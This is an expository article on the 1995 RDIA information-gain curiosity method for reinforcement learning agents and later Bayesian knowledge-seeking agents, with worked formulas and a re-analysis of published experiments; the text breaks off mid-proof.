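# Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1995 information-gain model of curiosity

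## Curiosity as a reward before 1995

Reinforcement driven information acquisition (RDIA) is an exploration method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that observes and acts) learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, designed it for an agent with no outside task. Designers normally reward an agent for something useful, such as winning a game. This agent instead earns reward for how much each observation changes its estimates of how the world responds to its actions. Researchers now call this intrinsic reward, because it comes from the agent's own learning, and call the resulting behaviour artificial curiosity.

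The method combined two lines of research that had developed largely separately. Schmidhuber had been building curious agents since 1990, and statisticians had been measuring the value of experiments since the 1950s.

### A world with chance in it

In a Markov environment, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. For example, a robot might operate in a building with three rooms and have two actions, stay and move. Both actions work reliably in rooms 1 and 2. Room 3 has a turntable for a floor, so either action takes the robot to one of the three rooms, each with equal probability.

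| Room and action | Next: room 1 | Next: room 2 | Next: room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, either action | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The robot starts without this table and has to fill it in, and the simplest way is to count. For each pair of state and action it computes

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{times this outcome followed}}{\text{times the robot tried this pair}}$$

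These estimates, one distribution for each state-action pair, make up the robot's transition model. Suppose the robot has tried one action on the turntable four times and has come out twice in room 1 and once each in rooms 2 and 3. Its estimates are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These are maximum likelihood estimates, meaning that no other probabilities would make those four outcomes more likely. For a pair the robot has never tried, the fraction is zero over zero, and Storck and colleagues set the estimates to zero, "somewhat arbitrarily" as they admit, so an untried pair has no proper distribution.

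Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution contains:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

with $0 \ln 0$ counted as 0. Moving out of room 1 has entropy 0, since only one thing can happen. The turntable has entropy $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the most that three outcomes allow. The robot's estimate after four rides has entropy 1.04, so the robot slightly underrates how random the turntable is.

To compare two distributions directly one can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

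$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

With the robot's estimate as $p$ and the truth as $q$, this comes to $\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac32 + \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac34 \approx 0.059$. After a hundred rides that split 34, 33 and 33, it would be about 0.0001, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The divergence isn't quite a distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ changes it, in this example to 0.057. It is also infinite whenever $q$ gives probability zero to something that $p$ allows. Counting runs into that problem early on, because it gives probability zero to any outcome the robot hasn't seen yet.

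### A rule for learning what pays

A transition model predicts outcomes but doesn't choose actions. For choosing, both Schmidhuber's 1991 system and RDIA use Q-learning, a rule from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. The agent keeps a number $Q(S,a)$ for each state $S$ and action $a$, its running estimate of the long-run discounted reward of taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. "Discounted" means that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward now. At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$, but now and then picks one at random. It then observes the reward $R$ and the new state $S'$, and updates:

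$$Q(S,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(S,a) + \alpha\left(R + \gamma \max_b Q(S',b)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience shifts the old value.

Suppose that riding the turntable gives a reward of 1, that nothing else gives any reward, and that every $Q$ starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first ride raises the value of riding to 0.5. The next time the robot moves from room 2 into room 3, it receives no reward, but the value of that move rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The value of a later move from room 1 to room 2 rises to about 0.10. The reward for riding has now raised the value of moves in both earlier rooms, so a robot in room 1 heads for the turntable.

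The rule does not depend on where $R$ comes from. A designer can supply $R$, or the agent can compute it from the state of its own model.

### Paying for error

In a 1990 technical report, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors in its own predictions. He presented the scheme at a conference on adaptive behaviour in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). It uses two neural networks, a world model and a controller. The world model predicts the agent's next inputs from the history of inputs and actions, and is trained to reduce its errors. The controller chooses the actions and receives reward in proportion to those errors. Schmidhuber's later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), summarises this as "The loss of M is the gain of C", where M is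 the model and C is the controller.

The reward is meant to draw the controller to situations where the model's errors are high. As the model trains on these situations, its errors and the reward both fall, and the controller moves on to others. This is a good way to explore many deterministic environments.

Rewarding the controller for the model's prediction error fails when the agent faces a television screen that shows white noise. Consider one pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random and another that strictly alternates. At first the model predicts 0.5 for both, so each produces a squared error of 0.25 and the same reward. The model soon learns the alternating pixel, whose error drops to zero. For the random pixel, 0.5 was already the best possible prediction, so the error stays at 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps watching the random pixel can expect a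 total discounted reward of $0.25 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 2.5$, while the alternating pixel gives no further reward. Q-learning therefore correctly steers the agent to the noise and keeps it there, even though the model learns nothing more.

Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, concedes that the scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error will soon improve. That assumption fails for random processes and also for lawful ones that are too complicated for the model to learn, so either kind will trap the agent.

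### Paying for improvement

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) repaired the earlier scheme within a year by rewarding the change in the model's reliability instead of the model's error. A separate "confidence module" learns to estimate how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. It might track the share of past predictions that failed there, or the average size of the error. After each observation, the model and the confidence module both adjust, and the agent's reward is the resulting change in estimated reliability, plus any outside reward. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of these changes.

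On the random pixel, the expected error is 0.25 both before and after an observation, so the reward is zero. The alternating pixel produces a reward only while the model is learning it. As one would want, neither fully predictable nor hopelessly unpredictable input produces a lasting reward.

Schmidhuber also sketched a variant without the confidence module. A slow-learning network predicts how training will change the model's output, and the size of the predicted change is the reward. Noise pushes the output up and down, but over many observations these changes roughly cancel.

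The paper reports one experiment, which Reiner Wahnsiedler ran. The agent moved about a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and its model had to predict them. With the curiosity reward, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon found the states where it could learn something and concentrated on them. The tenfold figure is a maximum, and the paper gives no table, referring to a technical report for details. More important for later work, the error score covered only the deterministic reactions. The experiment is good evidence that the agent stopped wasting time on noise, but it doesn't show whether the agent could learn the probabilities of the random reactions.

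Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, argues that a reward for past improvement can still guide an agent towards something new. In his example, every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds white noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, and it can learn this from the rewards it has already had. He also acknowledges a weakness in the approach, which is that the reward disappears as the model improves, so the values Q-learning has to estimate keep changing. In the small 1991 world the agent coped by continually updating its values from recent experience, but nothing in the theory guaranteed that it would.

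Noise has remained a common problem for curious agents. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) trained several models and sent their agent where the models' predictions disagreed. Random noise makes all the predictions similarly uncertain, so it creates little disagreement. When the researchers added a random trap to a chain of states, the agent slowed down but still explored.

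### The value of an experiment

Statisticians had long been working on a question close to Schmidhuber's. Some experiments teach more than others; how much will a given one teach, before anybody has run it? Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built an answer on Claude Shannon's information theory, for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The experimenter starts with a probability for each hypothesis, works out how each possible result would shift those probabilities, and averages the information gained over the results, weighting each by how likely it is. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, treat this as an expected KL divergence:

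$$U(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,D\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the experiment, $y$ its result and $\theta$ the unknown quantity. (The divergence inside the brackets is what later work on knowledge-seeking agents calls Bayesian information gain.)

Suppose the turntable is rigged, and the robot's owner thinks it equally likely that it always delivers to room 1 or always delivers to room 2. A single ride shows which is true, so Lindley's measure gives it a value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Staying in room 1 has a value of zero, because both hypotheses predict the same result. Watching a noisy screen also has a value of zero, provided every hypothesis treats the noise as noise. Lindley's measure therefore avoided the noisy-screen problem more than thirty years before anyone built an agent susceptible to it.

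V. V. Fedorov's *Theory of Optimal Experiments* (1972) became a standard account of the wider field, much of which looks for measurements that reduce the spread of the estimates. A "D-optimal" design, for example, makes the joint confidence region for the unknown parameters as small as possible. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) brought the Bayesian approach into machine learning with three criteria for choosing the next data point, each for a different kind of information the learner might seek. All three assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and MacKay warns in the abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

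These methods identify the most valuable experiment but are much less useful for working out how to reach it. In the usual statistical setting that hardly matters, because the experimenter can mix any ingredients or sample any site next. In *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, Cohn (1994) distinguishes such problems, which have static constraints, from problems with dynamic constraints, where each action determines which experiments are available next. The three-room building has dynamic constraints. Once the robot knows rooms 1 and 2, both of its actions in room 1 have an expected information of zero, so a rule that looks one step ahead gives no reason to choose the door, although the turntable is only two moves away.

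Cohn's own method planned only one step ahead, and it did well on his problems. He simulated a two-jointed arm whose joints could turn by at most 36 and 18 degrees per step, and the learner chose each movement by how much it expected that movement to reduce its uncertainty. He estimated that random exploration would need about 3,380 examples to match what the learner achieved with 100. He also tried optimizing whole trajectories, so the idea of planning a path already existed in this tradition, but he found no measurable gain on average. However, the arm probably suits a one-step rule, because it sweeps through its whole range and there is something to learn almost everywhere.

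Statisticians have since given planning more attention. Huan and colleagues describe how to treat a series of experiments as a Markov decision process in which the reward is information gain and each choice of experiment takes later ones into account. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still uses Lindley's measure, but has a neural network choose the experiments to maximize the total gain over the sequence.

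### The gap in 1995

Storck and colleagues criticized earlier work on active exploration (Schmidhuber's 1991 papers and a 1992 system by Thrun and Möller) for being "limited to deterministic environments" and for relying on "ad-hoc elements" where it could have used information theory.

The first complaint is slightly unfair to the 1991 system, which did run in a partly random world, but the complaint holds in a narrower sense. That system learned to ignore randomness, and some randomness is worth studying. A model that predicts a single room as the turntable's next stop will be right a third of the time, whether the robot has taken four rides or four thousand. Its failure rate never improves, even as the robot's estimates of the odds become more accurate. An agent rewarded only for reducing its failures would therefore leave the turntable, the only place in the building where it still had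 something to learn.

The second complaint fits the methods that Cohn listed the year before: going to states the agent has not visited, going where it performs badly, repeating actions that improved performance in similar situations, or maintaining a heuristic "confidence map". These strategies were successful, as Cohn noted, but they had no common measure of how much the agent had learned about the probabilities of its world from one observation.

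## The 1995 method and how well it worked

An RDIA agent keeps two sets of numbers: its transition model and the values that Q-learning estimates. In each step, the agent does four things:

1. It picks an action in the usual Q-learning way.
2. It observes the next state and adds one to two counters, one for this state-action pair and one for this outcome of the pair.
3. It recomputes the estimated probabilities for the pair and measures how much they have changed. Storck and colleagues call this change $D$.
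4. It passes $D$ to Q-learning as the reward for the step.

Q-learning then passes the reward back to the moves that led to it, as with the turntable. The method takes little computation, because each observation changes the estimates for only one pair.

### Three measures of change

Write $\hat p$ for a pair's estimates before the observation and $\hat p'$ for the estimates after it. The 1995 paper defines three versions of the reward:

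$$D_{\text{abs}} = \sum_k |\hat p'_k - \hat p_k| \qquad D_{\text{ent}} = |H(\hat p') - H(\hat p)| \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k \hat p'_k \ln \frac{\hat p'_k}{\hat p_k}$$

The 1995 method can measure the change in its probability estimates in three ways. The first adds up the sizes of the changes in the individual probabilities, the second takes the change in entropy, and the third is the KL divergence of the new estimates from the old.

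The argument for the first version starts from a standard statistical bound, by which the likely error of the estimates after $c$ trials of a pair is at most proportional to $1/c$. An agent should therefore prefer pairs it has rarely tried. But a reward of $1/c$ would also keep sending the agent back to actions that always have the same result, so Storck and colleagues reward changes in the estimates, which stop at once for such actions.

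Zero counts need special rules. In the first two versions, the first trial of a pair gives no reward. The KL version leaves out of the sum any outcome whose estimate is zero before or after the observation.

Later authors often mention only the third version. For instance, *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2018) describes the 1995 reward as the KL divergence between successive models. But Storck and colleagues tabulated results only for the other two versions, which they say worked best.

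To see how the three behave, suppose an action has led to outcome A eight times and outcome B twice, and the next outcome is B. The estimated probabilities of A and B change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 8/11 and 3/11. The table compares this with the same event after a hundred trials.

| Reward | 8 A and 2 B, then B | 80 A and 20 B, then B | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.145 | 0.0158 | 9 |
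| Entropy difference | 0.086 | 0.0108 | 8 |
| KL divergence | 0.0153 | 0.00019 | 79 |

Storck and colleagues state that all three rewards are proportional to $1/c$ for large $c$, and conclude that the choice between them should make no essential difference. For the KL version this is wrong, as a short expansion shows. (The expansion isn't in the 1995 paper, and neither are the other calculations in this subsection.)

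When outcome $k$ arrives after $c$ trials, its estimate rises by $(1-\hat p_k)/(c+1)$, and every other estimate $\hat p_l$ falls by $\hat p_l/(c+1)$. The absolute changes therefore add up to exactly $2(1-\hat p_k)/(c+1)$, which does shrink as $1/c$. For the KL version, call the changes $\delta_l$ and expand the logarithm:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_l (\hat p_l + \delta_l)\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta_l}{\hat p_l}\right) \approx \sum_l \delta_l + \frac12 \sum_l \frac{\delta_l^2}{\hat p_l}$$

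The first sum is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the changes cancel. Only the squared changes remain, and they give

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1-\hat p_k}{2\,\hat p_k\,(c+1)^2}$$

For the hundred-trial case, this approximation gives 0.000196, and the exact value is 0.000194. The expansion holds once the agent has seen every possible outcome. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) uses a different KL divergence, which does shrink as $1/c$. It compares the agent's successive beliefs about the unknown probabilities, whereas the 1995 formula compares successive point estimates.

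The three versions also favour different pairs. Storck and colleagues wanted the agent to spend more time on high-entropy pairs. The absolute version does this. Its reward, averaged over the two possible next outcomes, is 0.091 for a pair that has led to A five times and B five times, and 0.058 for a pair that has led to A eight times and B twice. The entropy version reverses the order, giving 0.004 for the even pair and 0.038 for the uneven one, because entropy is at its maximum at equal odds and a small shift in the estimates barely changes it. The KL version gives about 0.004 for both.

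The KL version has a worse problem when an outcome appears for the first time. Its old estimate was zero, so a true KL divergence would be infinite, but the rule drops that term. What remains is the old outcomes, whose estimates have all shrunk by the factor $c/(c+1)$. Together they give

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{c}{c+1} \ln \frac{c}{c+1}$$

which is negative. An agent that discovers a second outcome on its second trial receives −0.35, and one that discovers a new outcome after ten trials receives −0.087. Taken as printed, then, the formula punishes the agent for finding out that something new can happen. This may be why the KL version did less well than the other two, though the paper gives no figures for it and no explanation.

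All three versions also fail to reward learning about an action that always has the same result. The first trial takes the agent from complete ignorance to a perfect estimate, but earns nothing under the zero-count rules. Later trials earn nothing because the estimate stays at 1. In a world without chance, the agent would never receive any reward, and its values would give it no reason to try anything new.

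### Two test worlds

The first test world has ten states in a row and ten actions. In states 1 to 9, nine of the actions leave the agent where it is and the tenth moves it up one state. In state 10, every action sends it to one of the ten states with equal probability. Ninety of the hundred state-action pairs are therefore deterministic, and the agent can learn each of them from a single visit. The other ten, all in state 10, need many visits.

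Storck and colleagues compared RDIA with an agent that acted at random. They scored each by the sum of the KL divergences between its estimates and the true probabilities, so a lower score is better.

| Trials | Random search | RDIA, entropy | RDIA, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204.93 | 204.93 | 204.93 |
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 | 5.30 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
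| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Random search scores better than RDIA through 8,192 trials, but RDIA scores better from 16,384 on. After 65,536 trials, both versions of RDIA have a better score than random search has after 262,144.

Storck and colleagues attribute RDIA's slow start to the time it needs to find out where it can learn something. The figures suggest a second cause. The opening score of 204.93 is 89 times $\ln 10$, which is the score one gets by treating each untried deterministic pair as equally likely to lead to any of ten states. If the scores were computed this way, 67.73 after 1,024 trials means that RDIA had still not tried nearly thirty of the ninety deterministic pairs, while random search had tried practically all of them. This would be expected, because the reward for deterministic pairs is always zero.

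Random search's score gets worse between 4,096 and 16,384 trials, even though the agent is still collecting data. This is probably because the score, like the KL reward, leaves out outcomes the agent hasn't seen, so a state-action pair with very few trials looks better known than it is.

The second world has the same layout with 100 states and 100 actions, or 10,000 state-action pairs. Storck and colleagues ran only the entropy version here, and they changed the score to the number of steps each agent needed for the summed entropies of all its estimated distributions to reach a given total. The true total is $100 \ln 100 \approx 460.517$, all of it from state 100.

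| Entropy reached | Steps, random search | Steps, RDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| 370 | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁶ |
| 459 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 460 | not computed | 6.8 × 10⁷ |

At 459, RDIA is about sixty times as fast. Nearly all of this speedup comes from the layout of the world. State 100 sends the agent back to a random state, on average 49.5 moves below the top. A random agent picks the climbing action once in a hundred steps, so it returns to state 100 about once every 4,950 steps, while an agent that climbs directly returns about once every 50.

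One can check this against the published numbers. An entropy estimate based on $c$ trials with $n$ possible outcomes is too low by about $(n-1)/2c$ on average. To bring the total within 1.517 of the true value, an agent has to try each of the hundred actions in state 100 about 3,260 times, which takes about 326,000 visits. At one visit every 4,950 steps, random search needs 1.6 billion steps, which matches the figure in the table. RDIA's 26 million steps amount to one visit every 80 steps. That is close to the rate of an agent that climbs straight to state 100, allowing for the time RDIA spent learning the route and its occasional random moves. By the same calculation, random search would have needed about 4.7 billion steps to reach 460, a run that Storck and colleagues skipped for lack of computing time.

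Q-learning therefore worked as intended. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward in state 100 is worth only about 0.00003 of its size to an agent in state 1, but RDIA still found its way up because nothing else in the world gave any reward. The entropy version succeeded here for the same reason, despite its bias against equal odds, since any positive reward was more than the agent could get elsewhere. The choice of reward would matter much more in a world with several random places of different kinds.

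The second score also does not show RDIA's main weakness, because by the paper's convention an untried pair has zero entropy, and so does a deterministic pair that the agent has learned correctly. An agent could therefore reach 460 with thousands of the 9,900 deterministic pairs still untried. The experiment is strong evidence that RDIA can find a distant source of randomness and study it efficiently, but weaker evidence that RDIA learns a whole world quickly.

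### A re-test in other worlds

Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, tested a version of the method against several rivals, in 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three kinds:

- Dense Worlds have ten states and four actions, and any action can lead to any state.
- Mazes have 36 rooms and four noisy directions of movement, with 30 transporters in the walls that all lead to the same room.
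- 1-2-3 Worlds have ten states and three actions, which lead to one, two or three equally likely states.

The score was again a sum of KL divergences between the true probabilities and the agent's estimates. Little and Sommer's version of RDIA generally did worse than random action. They describe slow learning at first and then "eventual catching-up", and point out that the 1995 results followed the same pattern. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011), an earlier account of the work, reports that the early deficit was statistically clear in Dense and 1-2-3 Worlds but not in Mazes.

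Their version differed from the original by using the KL reward, for which the 1995 paper has no results, and by replacing the raw counts with Bayesian estimates. In Dense Worlds, for example, the agent starts as if it had already seen every outcome once. No possible outcome then has probability zero, so the first trial of a pair can earn a reward and a new outcome never brings a penalty. The changes remove the worst faults of the printed KL formula, so those faults can't explain the poor result.

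Differences between the worlds explain part of this. In the 1995 worlds, everything that took long to learn was in one state that random actions rarely reached. In a Dense World, an agent acting at random reaches every state and learns almost as fast as one that can jump to any state, so a cleverer method has little to gain. Mazes are closer to the 1995 worlds because an agent has to plan its way to distant rooms, but there is something to learn in every room.

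The length of the run matters too. In the 1995 paper's ten-state world, RDIA took the lead only after between 80 and 160 trials per state-action pair, so a shorter comparison would have made it look like a failure there as well.

Little and Sommer suggest that the older methods' poor results don't mean they are bad at their original purpose, which was to help agents collect external rewards. This defence doesn't apply to RDIA, because its purpose was to learn a model, which is what Little and Sommer measured.

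Little and Sommer's own alternative changes both the reward and how the agent plans. Before acting, the agent works out how each possible outcome would change its estimates, takes the KL divergence for each, and averages them using its current probabilities. They call the result predicted information gain, and prove that it equals the expected fall in the agent's total error, provided the agent starts from the right prior (its initial probabilities for what the world might be like). RDIA can only reward an action after the agent has tried it, but the agent can calculate predicted information gain for untried actions too. The agent plans by value iteration. At every step, it uses its current transition model to work backwards from ten steps ahead and find the action with the highest total gain.

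Predicted gain with value iteration beat the older methods in Mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds. In the 2011 study, Little and Sommer swapped the parts to find out which was responsible. Predicted gain with Q-learning did about as badly as their version of RDIA. The RDIA reward with value iteration did as well as predicted gain with value iteration in Mazes, but not in 1-2-3 Worlds. Q-learning therefore seems to be most of the problem. It updates the value of a state-action pair only when the agent returns to it, so values can reflect past learning rather than what remains to be learned, and information about a better place spreads slowly. Value iteration recalculates every value at each step. In the 1995 worlds the delay did little harm, because the best place to learn never changed.

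Value iteration guarantees an optimal plan only if rewards are fixed and the world is known, and neither holds for a learning agent. In practice, not knowing the world mattered little. When Little and Sommer let the planner use the true probabilities, it improved only in Mazes, and only slightly. Value iteration also needs much more computation as the number of states grows, while the computation for an RDIA step remains small.

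### Limits the authors named

Storck and colleagues knew that random search was a weak baseline, and they proposed comparing their method with stronger baselines such as Leslie Kaelbling's Interval Estimation algorithm. They also suggested replacing the table of $Q$ values with a neural network, although they noted that the theory behind combining Q-learning with neural networks was still weak.

Curiosity may not help an agent that has to collect outside reward while it explores. In a 1994 student project in Munich, Storck had found one environment where exploration helped the agent exploit its knowledge sooner, and another where curiosity slowed it down. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite both cases in the 1995 paper, warn that curiosity may "kill the cat", and leave open how best to combine exploring with collecting reward. Little and Sommer later found that the models their planner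 learned were consistently among the best for finding routes and collecting rewards, but their agents finished exploring before the tests began, so exploration took no time away from the tasks.

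## Bayesian information gain and knowledge-seeking agents, from 2011

The 1995 agent keeps one set of estimates and earns reward when an observation changes them. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every environment it considers possible, and its reward is how much an observation changes those probabilities. This removes most of the faults in the 1995 rewards. It also let researchers prove what a curious agent will learn, first in finite Markov environments and later in any environment that a computer program can describe.

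### Measuring a change of belief

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know about its world, and $h$ for its history of actions and observations. Sun and colleagues define the information gained when the history grows from $h$ to $h'$ as

$$g(h' \,\|\, h) = D\big(p(\theta \mid h')\,\|\,p(\theta \mid h)\big)$$

Lindley's measure is the average of this gain over the observations $O$ that might follow an action $a$. It equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown world:

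$$g(a \,\|\, h) = I(O;\theta \mid h,a) = H(O \mid h,a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(O \mid h,a,\theta)\big]$$

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the observation is to the agent. The subtracted term measures the noise, which is how unpredictable the observation would remain to someone who already knew exactly how the world works.

For a table of next-state probabilities, Sun and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to giving each next state a small imaginary count at the start. For an action with two outcomes, A and B, and one imaginary count for each, their formulas imply a gain of 0.116 when a further B follows eight As and two Bs, and 0.019 when it follows 80 As and 20 Bs. The gain falls by a factor of about 6, compared with 79 for the 1995 KL reward.

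Sun and colleagues prove that the expected gain from one more trial is always below

$$\frac{S-1}{2n}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible outcomes and $n$ the number of observations, imaginary ones included. In the example with ten real observations, $n$ is 12, the bound is 0.042 and the expected gain is 0.039. They also prove a lower bound that shrinks as $1/n$, so the expected gain can't fall any faster than that.

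The 1995 KL reward shrinks as $1/n^2$, faster than the $1/n$ of Bayesian information gain, because it measures how much the agent's prediction has changed rather than how much the agent has learned about the underlying probabilities. After $n$ observations, the agent's belief about a probability $p$ has a spread of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and one more observation shifts the centre of that belief by roughly $1/n$. This shift is of order $1/\sqrt n$ relative to the spread, and KL divergence grows with the square of that ratio, which gives $1/n$. The 1995 formula compares two successive predictions of the next outcome, and the spread of a prediction doesn't narrow with experience, so the same shift contributes only $1/n^2$.

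Information gains add up only in expectation, which complicates their use as a reward. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Heads brings a gain of 0.193, and tails on the next toss brings 0.265. Measured from the agent's starting beliefs, however, the gain from both tosses is only 0.125, less than from the first toss alone, because the tails undid much of what the heads had suggested. Expected gains do add up. After the heads, the agent can expect a gain of 0.137 from the next toss, which, added to the 0.193 it has already received, equals the 0.330 it can expect in total. Sun and colleagues conclude that information gain works as an additive reward only when an agent is planning ahead. Q-learning uses gains the agent has already received.

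### Planning for information

The best plan weighs what an action will teach against what the agent could learn from wherever the action takes it:

$$q(h,a) = g(a \,\|\, h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_{a'} q(hao,a')\Big]$$

Every imagined observation changes the agent's beliefs and so changes what is left to learn. With two actions and sixty possible observations, looking five steps ahead produces about 25 billion branches. The discount $\gamma$ is necessary because, even for a single coin, the total expected gain from $T$ tosses grows without limit, as $\log T$.

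As a shortcut, Sun and colleagues' agent assumes its beliefs will not change, solves the resulting Markov problem exactly, takes one step, updates its beliefs, and solves again. Little and Sommer's planner works similarly. Sun and colleagues prove that, in a finite Markov environment where every state can lead to every other, their agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the ratio of its approximate values to the exact ones tends to 1. Storck and colleagues had no such guarantee for RDIA.

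They tested the shortcut in a world of sixty states. Two clusters of five states, with random transitions inside them, sit at opposite ends of a fifty-state corridor with deterministic transitions. Over 4,000 steps, the planning agent moved back and forth between the clusters and gained information fastest, especially early on. An agent that looked only one step ahead also crossed the corridor, while a random agent rarely got through. A Q-learning agent, rewarded with the Bayesian gain of each observation, stayed in the cluster where it began.

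Q-learning got stuck because, under the prior in this experiment, the first three tries of the same corridor move yield gains of 3.12, 0.19 and 0.07, whereas the random transitions at home keep yielding information. The 1995 test worlds had no such distraction near the start. Sun and colleagues show a single typical run, which is weak evidence for a ranking of the four methods, but the reason for Q-learning's failure is general. A better reward doesn't help an agent that can't plan beyond a corridor where it learns little. Little and Sommer's experiments, which swapped rewards and planners, support the same conclusion.

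### From a table to every computable world

A Dirichlet prior still assumes that the world is Markov and that the agent can see which state it is in. One can drop both assumptions by letting an environment $\nu$ be any program that takes the whole history and returns probabilities for the next observation. Each environment gets a prior weight $w_\nu$, typically $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it. The agent's own prediction is the weighted mixture

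$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

and after each observation $e$ it multiplies every weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that uses this mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected outside reward. It can settle into a mediocre routine because it doesn't always explore enough to overcome a misleading prior.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) removed the external reward. He describes his agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction predicts with a Bayesian mixture but takes no actions. Orseau's agent acts to seek observations it considers improbable. Its reward is $-\xi(e)$ in one version and $-\ln \xi(e)$ in another, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability the mixture assigns to what the agent observes. The expected value of the second reward is the entropy of the agent's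 predictions.

In a deterministic world, the surprise of an observation equals its Bayesian information gain. Every candidate environment predicts one observation with certainty, so an observation that the agent gave a probability of 1/8 rules out environments that together held 7/8 of its belief. The surprise and the information gain are both $-\ln \tfrac18 \approx 2.08$. Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent's behaviour converges to optimal exploration for a class of planning horizons.

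The equivalence fails when observations are random. Suppose a screen shows one of sixteen images at random, and the agent already knows this. Every look will always have an expected surprise of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. A turntable that might be rigged in either of two ways offers only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and only once. Orseau's agent therefore chooses the screen and stays there, the same problem that Schmidhuber's error-seeking agent of 1990 had. In terms of the mutual information formula, Orseau's agent maximizes the first entropy without subtracting the noise.

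Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found another fault, which appears when programs may stop without producing anything. In their example, two worlds are equally likely. One action reveals which world the agent is in, but with probability 0.9 the world ends first. The other action gives the same observation in both worlds, and with probability 0.5 the world ends first. The agent's entropy formula assigns 0.432 to the revealing action and 0.5 to the useless one, so the agent prefers the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this problem, but the agent is still attracted to noise.

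### KL-KSA and its theorems

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, put the subtraction back. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes expected Bayesian information gain. For a way of acting $\pi$, a planning horizon $m$ and the current weights, its value is

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, D_m\big(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi\big)$$

where $D_m$ compares what environment $\nu$ and the mixture predict up to step $m$ if the agent follows $\pi$. This also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The definition works for any countable set of environments. The guarantees assume in addition that the true environment is in the set and has a positive prior weight.

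Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. An ordinary Bayesian agent is not guaranteed to do this. For example, an AIXI agent that always stays in room 1 will learn to predict room 1 perfectly but may remain wrong about the turntable forever.

The core of the argument is short if the prior has finite entropy. The agent can't expect to gain more information in total than that entropy, so the gain still on offer must shrink towards zero. Since the agent always follows the most informative plan, it must shrink for every other plan too. Now let $\mu$ be the true environment. No term in the sum is negative, so for every plan

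$$w_\mu\, D_m\big(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi\big) \le V^\pi$$

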